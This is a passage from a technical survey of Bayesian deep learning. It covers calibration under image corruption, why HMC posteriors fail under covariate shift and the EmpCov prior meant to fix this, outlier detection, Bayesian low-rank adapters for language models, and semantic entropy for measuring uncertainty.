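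Statisticians who work on generalised Bayes, which modifies Bayes' rule for models that are known to be wrong, often recommend temperatures above 1, usually because they worry that the posterior narrows too quickly. If a clerk enters every record twice, the likelihood counts each one twice, and tempering it with T = 2 restores the correct posterior. Ng and colleagues attribute the opposite advice in Bayesian deep learning to different aims and different data. Generalised Bayes mostly aims for reliable conclusions about the parameters of small models fitted to noisy data, while Bayesian deep learning aims for good predictions from large networks trained on nearly noiseless labels. Warm posteriors can protect conclusions about parameters, but they don't usually improve the log-likelihood of predictions.

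## Predictions on data unlike the training data

Most of the scores so far come from test data from the same source as the training data. In use, a network often receives different data, such as images from a dirty lens or a new hospital scanner. This distribution shift is a common reason for wanting a Bayesian neural network. Networks whose predictions agree on the training data can disagree on other data, and that disagreement should warn the user.

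A network has two tasks under distribution shift. Sometimes the input has changed but still belongs to one of the training classes, like a blurred photograph of a dog. The network should classify it as accurately as possible and lower its confidence to match any drop in accuracy. At other times the input belongs to none of the training classes, like a house number shown to an animal classifier. Any class the network predicts will be wrong, so it should have low confidence or trigger a separate warning. A method can do well at one task and badly at the other.

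### Corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared seven methods on both tasks. They trained image classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs and tested them on 16 types of corruption, including several kinds of noise and blur. Each type had five levels of intensity, which made 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The table gives the median over these versions and the upper quartile, the value that a quarter of them exceeded.

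| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet ECE, median | ImageNet ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet Brier, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
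| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.766 |
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |

Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the corruption increased, and good calibration on clean images did not guarantee good calibration on corrupted ones. Ensembles did best overall, and five members gave most of the benefit. Ovadia and colleagues rank dropout above temperature scaling and the last-layer methods, but the order depends on the score. On ImageNet, dropout had the second-best ECE but a worse Brier score than a single network. Ovadia and colleagues could not get full variational inference to work on ImageNet.

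Temperature scaling did well under mild corruption. Its lower-quartile ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.022, compared with 0.031 for the ensemble, but its upper-quartile ECE was 0.180, compared with 0.110. Its ECE rose more because it uses one divisor, fitted on clean data, for every input. For example, if a two-class network often produces an activation of 4, it assigns a probability of 0.98 in those cases. If it is right in only 95% of them, dividing by 1.36 corrects the probability to 0.95. If blur then reduces accuracy at that activation to 75%, the correct divisor is 3.64, but the network still divides by 1.36 and gives 0.95. An ensemble is partly protected because its members tend to disagree more on blurred images, which lowers the average confidence.

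Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in a data set of 37 million online advertisements by replacing categories in the data with random ones. Temperature scaling raised the median expected calibration error (ECE) of a single network from 0.097 to 0.113.

The ranking also changed on MNIST, where variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but the best Brier scores on heavily rotated or shifted ones. A method that looks robust on handwritten digits may therefore not be robust on photographs.

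The group tested whether the ensemble did better simply because it had more weights. Networks with twice as many filters were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals under medium or heavy corruption. This does not contradict Abe and colleagues' finding that larger networks matched the ensemble on clean images, because doubling the filters may not make one network as good as an ensemble of ten.

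### The HMC average did worse

Izmailov and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks from their HMC study on the same 16 corruptions and found that HMC was consistently less robust than deep ensembles and the minibatch sampler SGLD. One would expect the opposite, since the results above seem to favour averaging over many networks and HMC samples the posterior more accurately. Under heavy corruption, even one SGD network did better than the average of 720 HMC samples, although HMC was six percentage points more accurate on clean images. HMC did worse mainly in accuracy and log-likelihood, while the ECE results were mixed.

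Izmailov and colleagues concluded that good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that an approximate Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly. This undermines researchers' common practice of using such tests to argue for their approximations.

A follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), looked for the cause. Covariate shift means that the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not. The paper reports that on the most heavily pixelated images in the earlier experiment, which a person could still recognise, HMC was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for a single trained network.

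The group found the same weakness in smaller networks. With one heavier-tailed prior, a convolutional network averaged over HMC samples did no better than guessing on digits with added fog or brightness, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. HMC was most competitive on digits that had been moved, rotated or stretched.

### Weights that the training data never test

In MNIST, many pixels near the edge are black in every training image. Take one such pixel and a weight w that connects it to a hidden unit, with a standard normal prior. The weight affects the output only through the product wx, and x is zero in every training image. The likelihood is therefore the same for every value of w, and

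$$p(w \mid D) \propto \text{constant}\times p(w) = N(0,1)$$

After 60,000 images, the posterior for w is still the same as the prior. The MAP estimate is w = 0, because the prior is highest there and the likelihood does not depend on w.

If noise gives this pixel a value of 3 in a test image, the trained network multiplies it by zero. Three posterior samples with w = 0.8, −1.3 and 0.4 instead add 2.4, −3.9 and 1.2 to the hidden unit's input. Over the whole posterior, the added signal has a standard deviation of 3. With 100 such pixels, each receiving independent noise of standard deviation 3, the total added signal would have a standard deviation of 30. The group's actual prior had a standard deviation of 0.1, which reduces the 100-pixel figure to 3, still enough to disturb many hidden units.

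One might expect these random signals to cancel in the average, and in a model that is linear in its weights they do. A ReLU prevents this by replacing negative values with zero. If the unit's other inputs add up to zero, the trained network's unit outputs 0, but the posterior average is

$$E[\max(0,3w)] = \frac{3}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.20$$

The follow-up also proves that, under mild conditions, each sampled network's predicted class no longer depends on the rest of the image once the pixel is bright enough, so averaging the networks' predictions cannot recover the digit.

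The same problem arises whenever the training inputs never vary in some direction, because the data then leave some combination of first-layer weights undetermined. A pixel that is always black is one example, and two neighbouring pixels that are always equal are another. For the equal pixels, the data can determine only the sum of their weights into a hidden unit, w₁ + w₂. The difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior distribution, while the MAP estimate sets it to zero. If noise makes the pixels differ by d, it adds d(w₁ − w₂)/2 to the hidden unit's input.

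In a convolutional layer, each filter weight applies to many positions in the image, so a black pixel at the edge is not a problem by itself. The problem arises if the small patches covered by the filter obey such a linear rule in the training images. Moving a digit therefore does little damage, because the patches stay nearly the same, while noise breaks the rule in every patch.

Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation directly on MNIST. In directions where the training images barely varied, the HMC weights were distributed almost exactly as in the prior, while the trained network's weights were near zero. Noise in the 50 directions with the least variation hurt HMC but hardly affected the trained network. The two were about equally robust to noise in the 50 directions with the most variation. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in small networks, but it does not show that the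 mechanism accounts for all of the loss in ResNet-20.

It also explains a result from the original HMC study. When the group added noise of standard deviation 3 to MNIST digits, HMC was much less accurate than SGD at T = 1 but matched it at T = 0.001. Cooling the whole posterior also narrows the prior, so an unused weight with a standard normal prior has a standard deviation of 0.03 at T = 0.001. Tempering only the likelihood would leave it at 1. But in the follow-up, a temperature of 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise and reduced accuracy on brightened and striped digits.

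The problem in this example is the prior, not Bayes' rule. The prior assumes that a pixel that was always black in the training data is no less important than any other, which is a bad assumption for reading digits. Given that assumption, the network's predictions should be uncertain when the pixel lights up.

### Why cheaper methods are less affected

Deep ensembles avoid most of the random signal, because weight decay pulls the unused weights towards zero in every member. Anchored ensembles should reintroduce it, because they pull each member towards its own draw from the prior. Linearised Laplace leaves the unused weights as uncertain as they were under the prior, so its predictions should become less confident on a noisy image, but its average output still equals the trained network's.

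Mean-field variational inference usually underestimates the spread of a ridge-shaped posterior, and here that defect helps. If two pixels are always equal in the training data, the data don't determine the difference between their weights. The approximation is narrow even in that difference, so it adds little random signal when the pixels differ. This doesn't help with a pixel that is always black in training, because the approximation can match the prior on that pixel's weight exactly. The follow-up compared all three approaches on a fully connected MNIST network.

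| Test digits | Single trained network | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

Mean-field inference avoided most of HMC's loss on noise and brightness, but had almost the same accuracy as HMC on blurred and rescaled digits.

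Very small training sets cause the same trouble even without corruption. Fifty images of 784 pixels can vary in at most 50 of 784 possible directions, so most combinations of first-layer weights keep their prior distribution. With 50 training digits, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and a single trained network reached 66.4%, while both reached about 90% with 1,000. Neal's argument that scarce data do not require a smaller network depends on having a prior that suits the problem, and independent Gaussians over the first-layer weights evidently do not suit this one.

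### A prior based on the training inputs

The proposed remedy is to make the prior narrow in the directions where the inputs do not vary. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs, after subtracting their mean. The empirical covariance prior, or EmpCov, gives the weights into each first-layer unit the distribution

$$w \sim N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)$$

where α sets the overall scale (it is not MacKay's α) and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs have variance s², the weights have a prior variance of αs² + ε. For the pixel that is always black, that is just ε. With ε = 0.0001, the weight has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a pixel value of 3 adds a random signal of 0.03 instead of 3. For convolutional layers, the method uses the covariance of the patches.

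The EmpCov prior is set using the training inputs but not their labels. This is legitimate and does not use the data twice, because the network only models labels given inputs.

EmpCov made HMC substantially more robust, and competitive with deep ensembles, on CIFAR-10 and with a fully connected network on MNIST. HMC with EmpCov was also the only version of HMC that consistently matched the ensembles' ECE and log-likelihood on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. With a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3% but did little for fog and brightness. Those corruptions raise the average pixel value, which shifts a filter's output by an amount proportional to the sum of its weights. A second prior that keeps this sum near zero greatly improved accuracy on both.

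Neither prior is a general solution. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, HMC with EmpCov still did worse than a single trained network. EmpCov can also make predictions worse when the inputs vary in a misleading way. The group gave the training digits ten extra pixels that revealed the correct label, then removed those pixels at test time. With a fully connected network, EmpCov lowered HMC's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0% and its log-likelihood from −0.60 to −1.15, because it allowed larger weights on those pixels.

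More fundamentally, EmpCov assumes that any change in a part of the input that was constant during training is irrelevant. This is sensible for sensor noise, but the network will also tend to ignore a tumour that appears in a part of the scan that was blank in every training image.

### Inputs that belong to no class

Outlier detection is usually scored by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is how often an outlier gets a higher outlier score than an input resembling the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. In the HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and treated low confidence as the sign of an outlier. The outliers were either CIFAR-100 images, which are similar photographs of other classes, or images of house numbers from the SVHN data set.

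| Method | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are specialised detectors that need only one trained network. ODIN applies a high temperature to the softmax and makes a small change to the input that tends to raise confidence more for images like the training data. The Mahalanobis method fits a Gaussian to the network's internal features for each class and measures how far a new input's features are from the nearest Gaussian.

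HMC was slightly better than the ensemble on both sets, but the difference on CIFAR-100 is too small to matter. On house numbers, HMC was much further behind the best detector, the Mahalanobis method. HMC ranks a familiar photograph as more likely to be an outlier than a house number in about 12% of pairs, compared with 0.9% for the Mahalanobis method. The comparison has two limits. It uses HMC's total confidence, and using the disagreement among its samples instead might have given a different result. Some specialised detectors also need examples of outliers for tuning, which was one reason Ovadia and colleagues left such methods out of their benchmark.

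Ovadia and colleagues found that a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input resembles the training data. They trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and mixed sequences from 60 other classes into the test data. Even for the best method, the ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions with confidence above 0.9 were right. On newsgroup posts, only the ensemble consistently became less certain when the posts came from topics outside the training set. The two last-layer methods did worse than a single network.

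### Why an exact posterior can miss an outlier

Francesco D'Angelo and Christian Henning argued in 2021 that better inference would not necessarily make Bayesian neural networks uncertain on data unlike the training data. A Bayesian neural network models the label given the input, so Bayes' rule does not require it to be uncertain where inputs are rare. It is uncertain where the functions that fit the data disagree, and the prior determines which functions those are. To exclude approximation error, they studied infinitely wide networks, for which the posterior is an exact Gaussian process. With common architectures, the uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training inputs, and they found the same behaviour in finite networks.

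The infinite ReLU network from the earlier example, with a single training input x of length 1, shows how this can happen. Its output has a standard deviation of 0.30 at x. Dividing the input of such a network by ten divides its output by ten, so the standard deviation at x/10 is 0.03. The prediction is therefore ten times more certain at x/10, where there is no training data, than at the only training point.

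A Gaussian process whose kernel depends only on the distance between inputs becomes more uncertain away from the training data, as it should. With the kernel exp(−d²/2ℓ²) and ℓ = 0.3, the standard deviation is again 0.30 at x, but almost 1, the prior value, at x/10. However, kernels that compare images pixel by pixel in this way classify photographs poorly. A network generalises well because its prior relates images that are far apart in pixels, but the same relations can make it confident about an image unlike those it was trained on. D'Angelo and Henning concluded that this trade-off may make Bayesian neural networks a poor choice for detecting outliers in practice.

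Improving predictions on corrupted images can similarly make those images harder to detect. The unused weights that ruin predictions on noisy digits also make the sampled networks disagree about those digits, and this disagreement can be used to flag them. EmpCov improves the predictions by removing much of the disagreement.

### Measuring distance directly

Several recent methods directly measure how closely an input resembles the training data, using one pass through one network. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) uses the distance from the input's features to the centre of each class, and deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) estimates the density of training features around the input's features. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate these methods in the top tier for outlier detection and note that they need far less computation than an ensemble, but still call deep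 ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty overall. The ratings are qualitative judgements based on many published experiments, not results from one controlled benchmark, so small differences in rank mean little.

A distance detector responds only to input differences that change the features. If training has set the weight on a pixel to zero, changing that pixel affects neither the features nor the measured distance. A large distance also does not measure how often the network will be right on a blurred photograph, and Gillis and Trappenberg list calibration under distribution shift among the open problems.

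## Bayesian uncertainty in large pretrained models

A language model is a network that predicts the next token from the tokens before it. Developers pretrain it on a very large, general collection of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller data set for a particular task. Computing a full posterior over all its weights is infeasible. Meta's openly released LLaMA2-7B has 7 billion weights, so the posterior's covariance matrix would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries and fill about 200 exabytes. For a small image classifier, HMC took about 70,000 passes through the training data to draw each sample of the weights. Pretraining a language model usually involves about one pass through most of the text, so at that rate a single sample would take as much computation as 70,000 pretraining runs.

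A Gaussian with independent weights is less demanding, and Shen and colleagues trained one for a GPT-2 model with 773 million weights. But this approach requires control of the pretraining. People who download a finished model rarely have its training text, so they cannot calculate the likelihood needed to compute a posterior over its weights.

Most researchers have therefore settled for a posterior over the few weights that change during fine-tuning. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) argue that fine-tuning is also where Bayesian methods are most useful. Large pretrained models already seem reasonably well calibrated, whereas fine-tuned ones are often overconfident, and fine-tuning data are scarce.

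### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{m\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times n}$$

With m = n = 4,096 and rank r = 8, W₀ has 16.8 million entries, while A and B have 65,536 between them. B starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins from the pretrained model's exact behaviour. Together, the pairs of A and B are known as an adapter. Writing Δ for all of its weights, the model average becomes

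$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, W_0, \Delta)\,p(\Delta \mid D)\,d\Delta$$

Here D is only the fine-tuning data, and W₀ is a constant. The average therefore treats the pretrained weights as exactly right.

Even this smaller posterior is awkward to approximate, because different values of A and B can give the same product BA. Doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged, as in the two-weight network where samples from a Laplace approximation predicted so badly. More generally, multiplying B by any invertible 8 × 8 matrix and A by its inverse leaves BA unchanged, so the weights in each adapted layer can move in 64 directions without affecting the output.

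### Laplace-LoRA

Yang and colleagues fit a Laplace approximation to a LoRA adapter after ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter for LLaMA2-7B has about 6 million weights, and its full curvature matrix would take 144 terabytes to store, so they use Kronecker factors for the adapter's matrices A and B separately. For A, one factor is 8 × 8 and the other is 4,096 × 4,096, as large as the weight matrix that LoRA avoids training. The method therefore stores only a low-rank version of the large factor and builds it up from the data without forming the whole matrix.

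To predict, Laplace-LoRA linearises the model around the trained adapter, which gives a Gaussian over the scores of the possible answers. It samples scores from this Gaussian without running the language model again, applies the softmax to each sample and averages the resulting probabilities. Yang and colleagues also tried closed-form approximations similar to MacKay's moderated outputs, but these did considerably worse, possibly because they ignore correlations between the scores.

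The group tested the method on six sets of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. On the small version of Winogrande, a test of common sense with two options per question, ordinary fine-tuning reached 67.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.312 and a log-likelihood of −3.15. Assigning each option a probability of one half would give a log-likelihood of −0.69. Averaging three separately fine-tuned adapters improved the log-likelihood only to −2.46, while Laplace-LoRA raised it to −0.60 and lowered the ECE to 0.021, with almost the same accuracy.

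Most of that improvement comes from lowering confidence on all questions. A model that is right 67% of the time would score −0.63 by assigning a confidence of 0.67 to every answer. Laplace-LoRA therefore did little better than this constant confidence, which does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Temperature scaling is therefore an important comparison. It needs held-out data, so Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment, reserving a fifth of the training set to tune both methods.

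| Questions | ECE, fine-tuned only | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Laplace-LoRA | Log-likelihood, fine-tuned only | Log-likelihood, temperature scaling | Log-likelihood, Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 0.308 | 0.128 | 0.078 | −2.75 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Winogrande, medium | 0.249 | 0.063 | 0.048 | −2.43 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.075 | −1.64 | −0.90 | −0.86 |
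| ARC-Easy | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.034 | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.41 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.035 | −0.71 | −0.67 | −0.62 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.019 | −0.43 | −0.35 | −0.34 |

Laplace-LoRA had the better log-likelihood on all six, but by at most 0.05. Its more practical advantage is that it can use the evidence to set its prior width and so does not need held-out data, which matters when there are only a few hundred examples.

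Laplace-LoRA was less successful on unfamiliar questions. A model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, which covers school science, was tested on four-option professional and academic questions. On law, Laplace-LoRA improved the log-likelihood from −2.12 to −1.74 and the ECE from 0.352 to 0.247. Assigning every option a probability of 0.25 would give a log-likelihood of −1.39. Laplace-LoRA beat that figure in only one of the four subjects tested, computer science, with −1.35.

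### Learning the spread during fine-tuning

In *BLoB*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) object that a Laplace approximation is limited to the solution that ordinary fine-tuning found. They instead apply Bayes by Backprop to the adapter, which learns the means and spreads together. They give each entry of A an independent Gaussian but learn B as a single matrix. If both were random, B would start as noise around zero, and averaging out the resulting fluctuations would take an impractical number of samples. Keeping B deterministic also halves the additional memory and removes most of the 64 redundant directions.

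Under this restriction, the random part of a layer's output is always B times a vector, so it lies in the space spanned by B's eight columns. A layer with 4,096 outputs can therefore represent uncertainty in only eight directions, which were fitted to the data during fine-tuning. The prior has the same structure and is centred on the pretrained weights, so the KL penalty pulls the model back towards W₀.

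Later methods store even less. ScalaBL (2025) puts a vector s of eight random numbers between the two matrices, so that W = W₀ + B diag(s) A, and learns a mean and a spread for each number. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) takes an already trained adapter and adds Gaussian noise of a single strength. It searches for the strongest noise that keeps performance on a reference data set within a chosen tolerance, so the amount of uncertainty depends on that tolerance as well as on the data.

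IVON can replace the usual optimiser and learn a spread for every entry of A and B, with no special design for adapters. In 2024, Cong and colleagues reported that IVON raised the accuracy of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights by 2.8 percentage points over AdamW and lowered the ECE by 0.046.

| Method | Random quantities | Spreads stored per 4,096 × 4,096 layer | Model runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
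| Laplace-LoRA | A and B | low-rank Kronecker factors | 1, plus gradients for each answer |
| BLoB | A | 32,768 | one per sample |
| ScalaBL | eight scaling factors | 8 | one per sample |
| Training-free | adapter weights | one number for the whole model | one per sample |
| IVON | A and B | 65,536 | one per sample |

### Where an adapter posterior helps

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared most of these methods on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. The text models had 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and the image-and-text models had up to 8 billion. Earlier adapter studies had mostly used models with no more than 7 or 8 billion weights, although the 2025 ScalaBL paper reported results for a model about four times that size.

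They first criticise the standard tests. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so there was almost nothing to adapt. On such data a Bayesian adapter is mainly a computationally heavy way to recalibrate the model, and temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and the training-free method on OpenBookQA at every model size. They therefore added tasks on which fine-tuning improves accuracy much more, such as matching a plotted curve to its formula (67.3% before, 96.6% after) and evaluating a diagram of a logic circuit (38.7% before, 84.2% after).

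On Winogrande, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than ordinary fine-tuning when the training set was small. As the training set grew, the scores of all the methods converged.

Samplawski and colleagues also added noise to radiology images and asked models medical questions about them. At the highest noise level, ordinary fine-tuned models stayed confident in their wrong answers. BLoB, ScalaBL, Laplace-LoRA and the training-free method were much less certain, but temperature scaling again did about as well.

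The clearest benefit came in active learning on the curve-matching task. Each model started with ten labelled examples, chose ten more, was retrained from scratch, and repeated the cycle. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA ended with better log-likelihoods than the point estimates. ScalaBL, which the same group had developed, did especially well. But each method was scored with its own predictions, so averaging over adapters could have improved the scores on small training sets whichever examples the method chose. The results therefore don't prove that weight disagreement picks better examples.

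Most of the extra computation happens during prediction. The benchmark averages ten samples, and each one needs a full run of the language model, however small the adapter. The single-pass method of Wieczorek and colleagues might avoid these repeated runs, but they tested it on image and image-and-text models without adapters.

Laplace-LoRA avoids repeated runs, and Yang and colleagues measured only 1% to 4% more memory and 2% to 14% more time for fine-tuning and building the approximation. When Samplawski and colleagues measured prediction, however, Laplace-LoRA was slower than an ordinary adapter, and its memory use grew much faster with model size than that of any other method they tested.

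### How epistemic uncertainty scales

If more data always reduced epistemic uncertainty quickly, the size of modern data sets would make Bayesian methods unnecessary. Rosso and colleagues set out to measure the rate. They trained the same network on growing subsets of the data and fitted a power law to its average epistemic uncertainty on a fixed test set:

$$\text{epistemic uncertainty} \propto N^{\gamma}$$

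Ten times as much data reduces uncertainty to a tenth if γ = −1, but only to about a third if γ = −0.5. For regular models, theory gives γ = −1, and the group confirmed that linearised Laplace approaches this rate in a small network. In deep networks, the exponent changed with the architecture, dropout rate and optimiser, and no theory yet predicts it. When the group combined dropout with an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss, epistemic uncertainty even rose with more data.

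Rosso and colleagues conclude that "so much data" is usually not enough to make epistemic uncertainty negligible. The evidence that this uncertainty follows an exact power law in dataset size is weaker than the smooth curves suggest. Many of the fits on small photographs use only four subsets, from 25% to 100% of the data, and many declining curves look like power laws over a fourfold range. Much of the work also uses Monte Carlo dropout with a fixed rate, so uncertainty that persists may be due more to dropout than to what the network has left to learn.

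The effect of model size on epistemic uncertainty depends on the method. Among ResNets with 12 to 60 million weights, epistemic uncertainty rose with size under IVON but stayed roughly flat under dropout. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, epistemic uncertainty fell slowly with size under dropout. The exponent was between 0 and −0.2, so doubling the model's size reduced uncertainty by at most 13%.

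### The flat curve for Phi-2

The most puzzling result is that a language model's uncertainty did not change with the amount of fine-tuning data. Rosso and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to Phi-2, a pretrained model from Microsoft, and fine-tuned it on growing subsets of two data sets, ARC and a collection of paired questions from Quora. They suggest that pretraining on a massive amount of text had already saturated the uncertainty.

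But pretraining text doesn't appear in the adapter's likelihood, so it can only act through W₀. It could, for example, make the model confident before fine-tuning starts. For two classes, an example to which the model gives probability p adds curvature in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so each example constrains a confident model's adapter about 25 times less, and the posterior stays close to the prior. Confidence also reduces the effect of the remaining uncertainty on predictions. Rosso and colleagues derive that the variance of a predicted probability is about [p(1 − p)]² times the variance of the activation. For the same activation variance, it is therefore about 640 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. These two effects could produce a low, flat curve, but the experiment does not test whether they did.

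An adapter posterior measures uncertainty about the correction learned in fine-tuning, assuming the pretrained model is correct. Suppose an output is w₀ + a, where w₀ comes from pretraining and a from the adapter. If w₀ has a standard deviation of 1 and a has a standard deviation of 0.1, the output's true standard deviation is about 1.0, but the adapter posterior gives only 0.1. An error learned in pretraining that the fine-tuning data never contradict will appear in the predictions of every sampled adapter, so the measured uncertainty can be low even when the model is wrong.

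Language models can also learn from examples in their prompt, without any change to the weights. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained a small transformer to infer an arithmetic rule from up to 32 worked examples. As they supplied more examples, accuracy rose steadily, but epistemic uncertainty first increased and then fell sharply. This pattern appeared with both IVON and last-layer Laplace, and a scaling law in the number of training examples alone would not capture it.

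### When averaging hides disagreement

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes a different way for epistemic uncertainty to disappear. Divide a large collection of trained networks into groups, average the predictions within each group, and measure how much the groups disagree. Mutual information splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{disagreement among all networks} = \text{disagreement between groups} + \text{average disagreement within groups}$$

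As the groups grow, their averages approach the same overall average, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero. Suppose half of all networks give a class a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. Single networks disagree by 0.92 bits, groups of ten by about 0.07 bits on average, and groups of 100 by about 0.007. The individual networks still disagree as much as before, but most of that disagreement is now between networks in the same group.

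Kirsch suspects that something similar happens inside a single wide network, because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles and understate epistemic uncertainty. In his experiments on handwritten digits, wider networks had lower mutual information at about the same accuracy. This agrees with Rosso and colleagues' vision transformer results but not with their IVON results, and Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations are possible.

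One of his supporting arguments is that infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent reach the same function from every random start. With the usual random starting weights, however, these networks still disagree away from the training data, where their predictions follow a Gaussian distribution across starts.

Disagreement can also shrink without becoming less useful. When Kirsch widened the digit networks, their disagreement shrank, but detection of clothing images slightly improved. When he divided 24 image classifiers into larger groups, however, the disagreement between groups became slightly worse at detecting house numbers. Ranking inputs requires only that unfamiliar ones score higher than familiar ones, but a fixed threshold, such as "ask a person when mutual information exceeds 0.1 bits", would be unsafe to carry over from a small model to a large one. Kirsch proposes splitting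 a trained network into sub-models to recover the hidden disagreement, and reports that this works on image classifiers, including vision transformers.

### Uncertainty from the answers alone

Several methods estimate a language model's uncertainty without any distribution over weights. The simplest uses the probability the model assigns to its answer. This works well when the answer is a single token such as "B", as in the adapter studies. It is misleading when the answer is a full sentence, because the probability is divided among all the ways to phrase the same answer.

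Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, but they warn that even a well-calibrated model may lose its calibration during fine-tuning.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, deals with the problem of phrasing. It samples several answers to the same question and groups those with the same meaning, using a second model to check whether each answer implies the other. With p(c) as the total probability of the answers in group c, it is

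$$-\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, in three wordings that appear three times, twice and once. The other four mean Sydney, in two wordings that appear twice each. The entropy over wordings is 2.25 bits, but the semantic entropy, which is computed over meanings, is 0.97 bits. If all ten answers meant Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero, even if the wordings varied.

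The entropy would also be zero if all ten answers had meant Sydney. Semantic entropy can detect answers that the model makes up differently each time, but not an error that it repeats each time. An adapter posterior also fails to detect such a repeated error when it comes from pretraining.

There is little evidence about whether methods that use only a model's outputs work better than those that estimate a posterior over its weights. Samplawski and colleagues say that output-only methods are often effective but cannot probe uncertainty in the weights. However, the only such method in their benchmark is temperature scaling, so the benchmark cannot show what the weight posterior adds.

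### Does large-scale AI need weight posteriors?

In a 2024 position paper, Papamarkou and 24 co-authors argued that large-scale AI needs Bayesian deep learning. They criticized the field for concentrating on accuracy with large image and text collections and neglecting uncertainty, active learning, continual learning and scientific data, areas where they expect Bayesian methods to help most. They acknowledged the computational obstacles and proposed combining Bayesian methods with large pretrained models. Many of the co-authors had developed the methods they recommended, including Laplace approximations and IVON.

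In a 2025 position paper on language-model agents, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argued that published definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other and lose their meaning in a conversation. If a user asks "When does the next train leave?" without naming a station, the agent's uncertainty looks aleatoric because more training data would not reduce it, but asking the user which station they mean would remove it. They recommended research on underspecified requests, follow-up questions, and ways to express uncertainty in language instead of as one or two numbers.

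When a single model is unsure of a historical date, the standard formula classes all of its uncertainty as aleatoric, even though the question has one right answer that the model could learn with further training. Averaging over adapters corrects this only to the extent that the sampled adapters give different dates.

The adapter results support Papamarkou and colleagues' argument for specialised tasks with few labels, particularly when the model is used to help choose which examples to label next. They give much less support to using a weight posterior in a general chatbot. Most of the tests had fixed lists of answers, and a distribution over weights cannot supply missing information such as the name of the station.

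None of these studies establishes that a leading AI developer used a weight posterior in a released model in 2026, though developers may use such methods internally without publishing them. The adapter experiments came mainly from universities and research institutes and used openly released models. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Bayesian language models had not been widely adopted, and suggested that this was because scaling them took a lot of computation and large pretrained models were already reasonably calibrated.

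## Using the uncertainty where errors are costly

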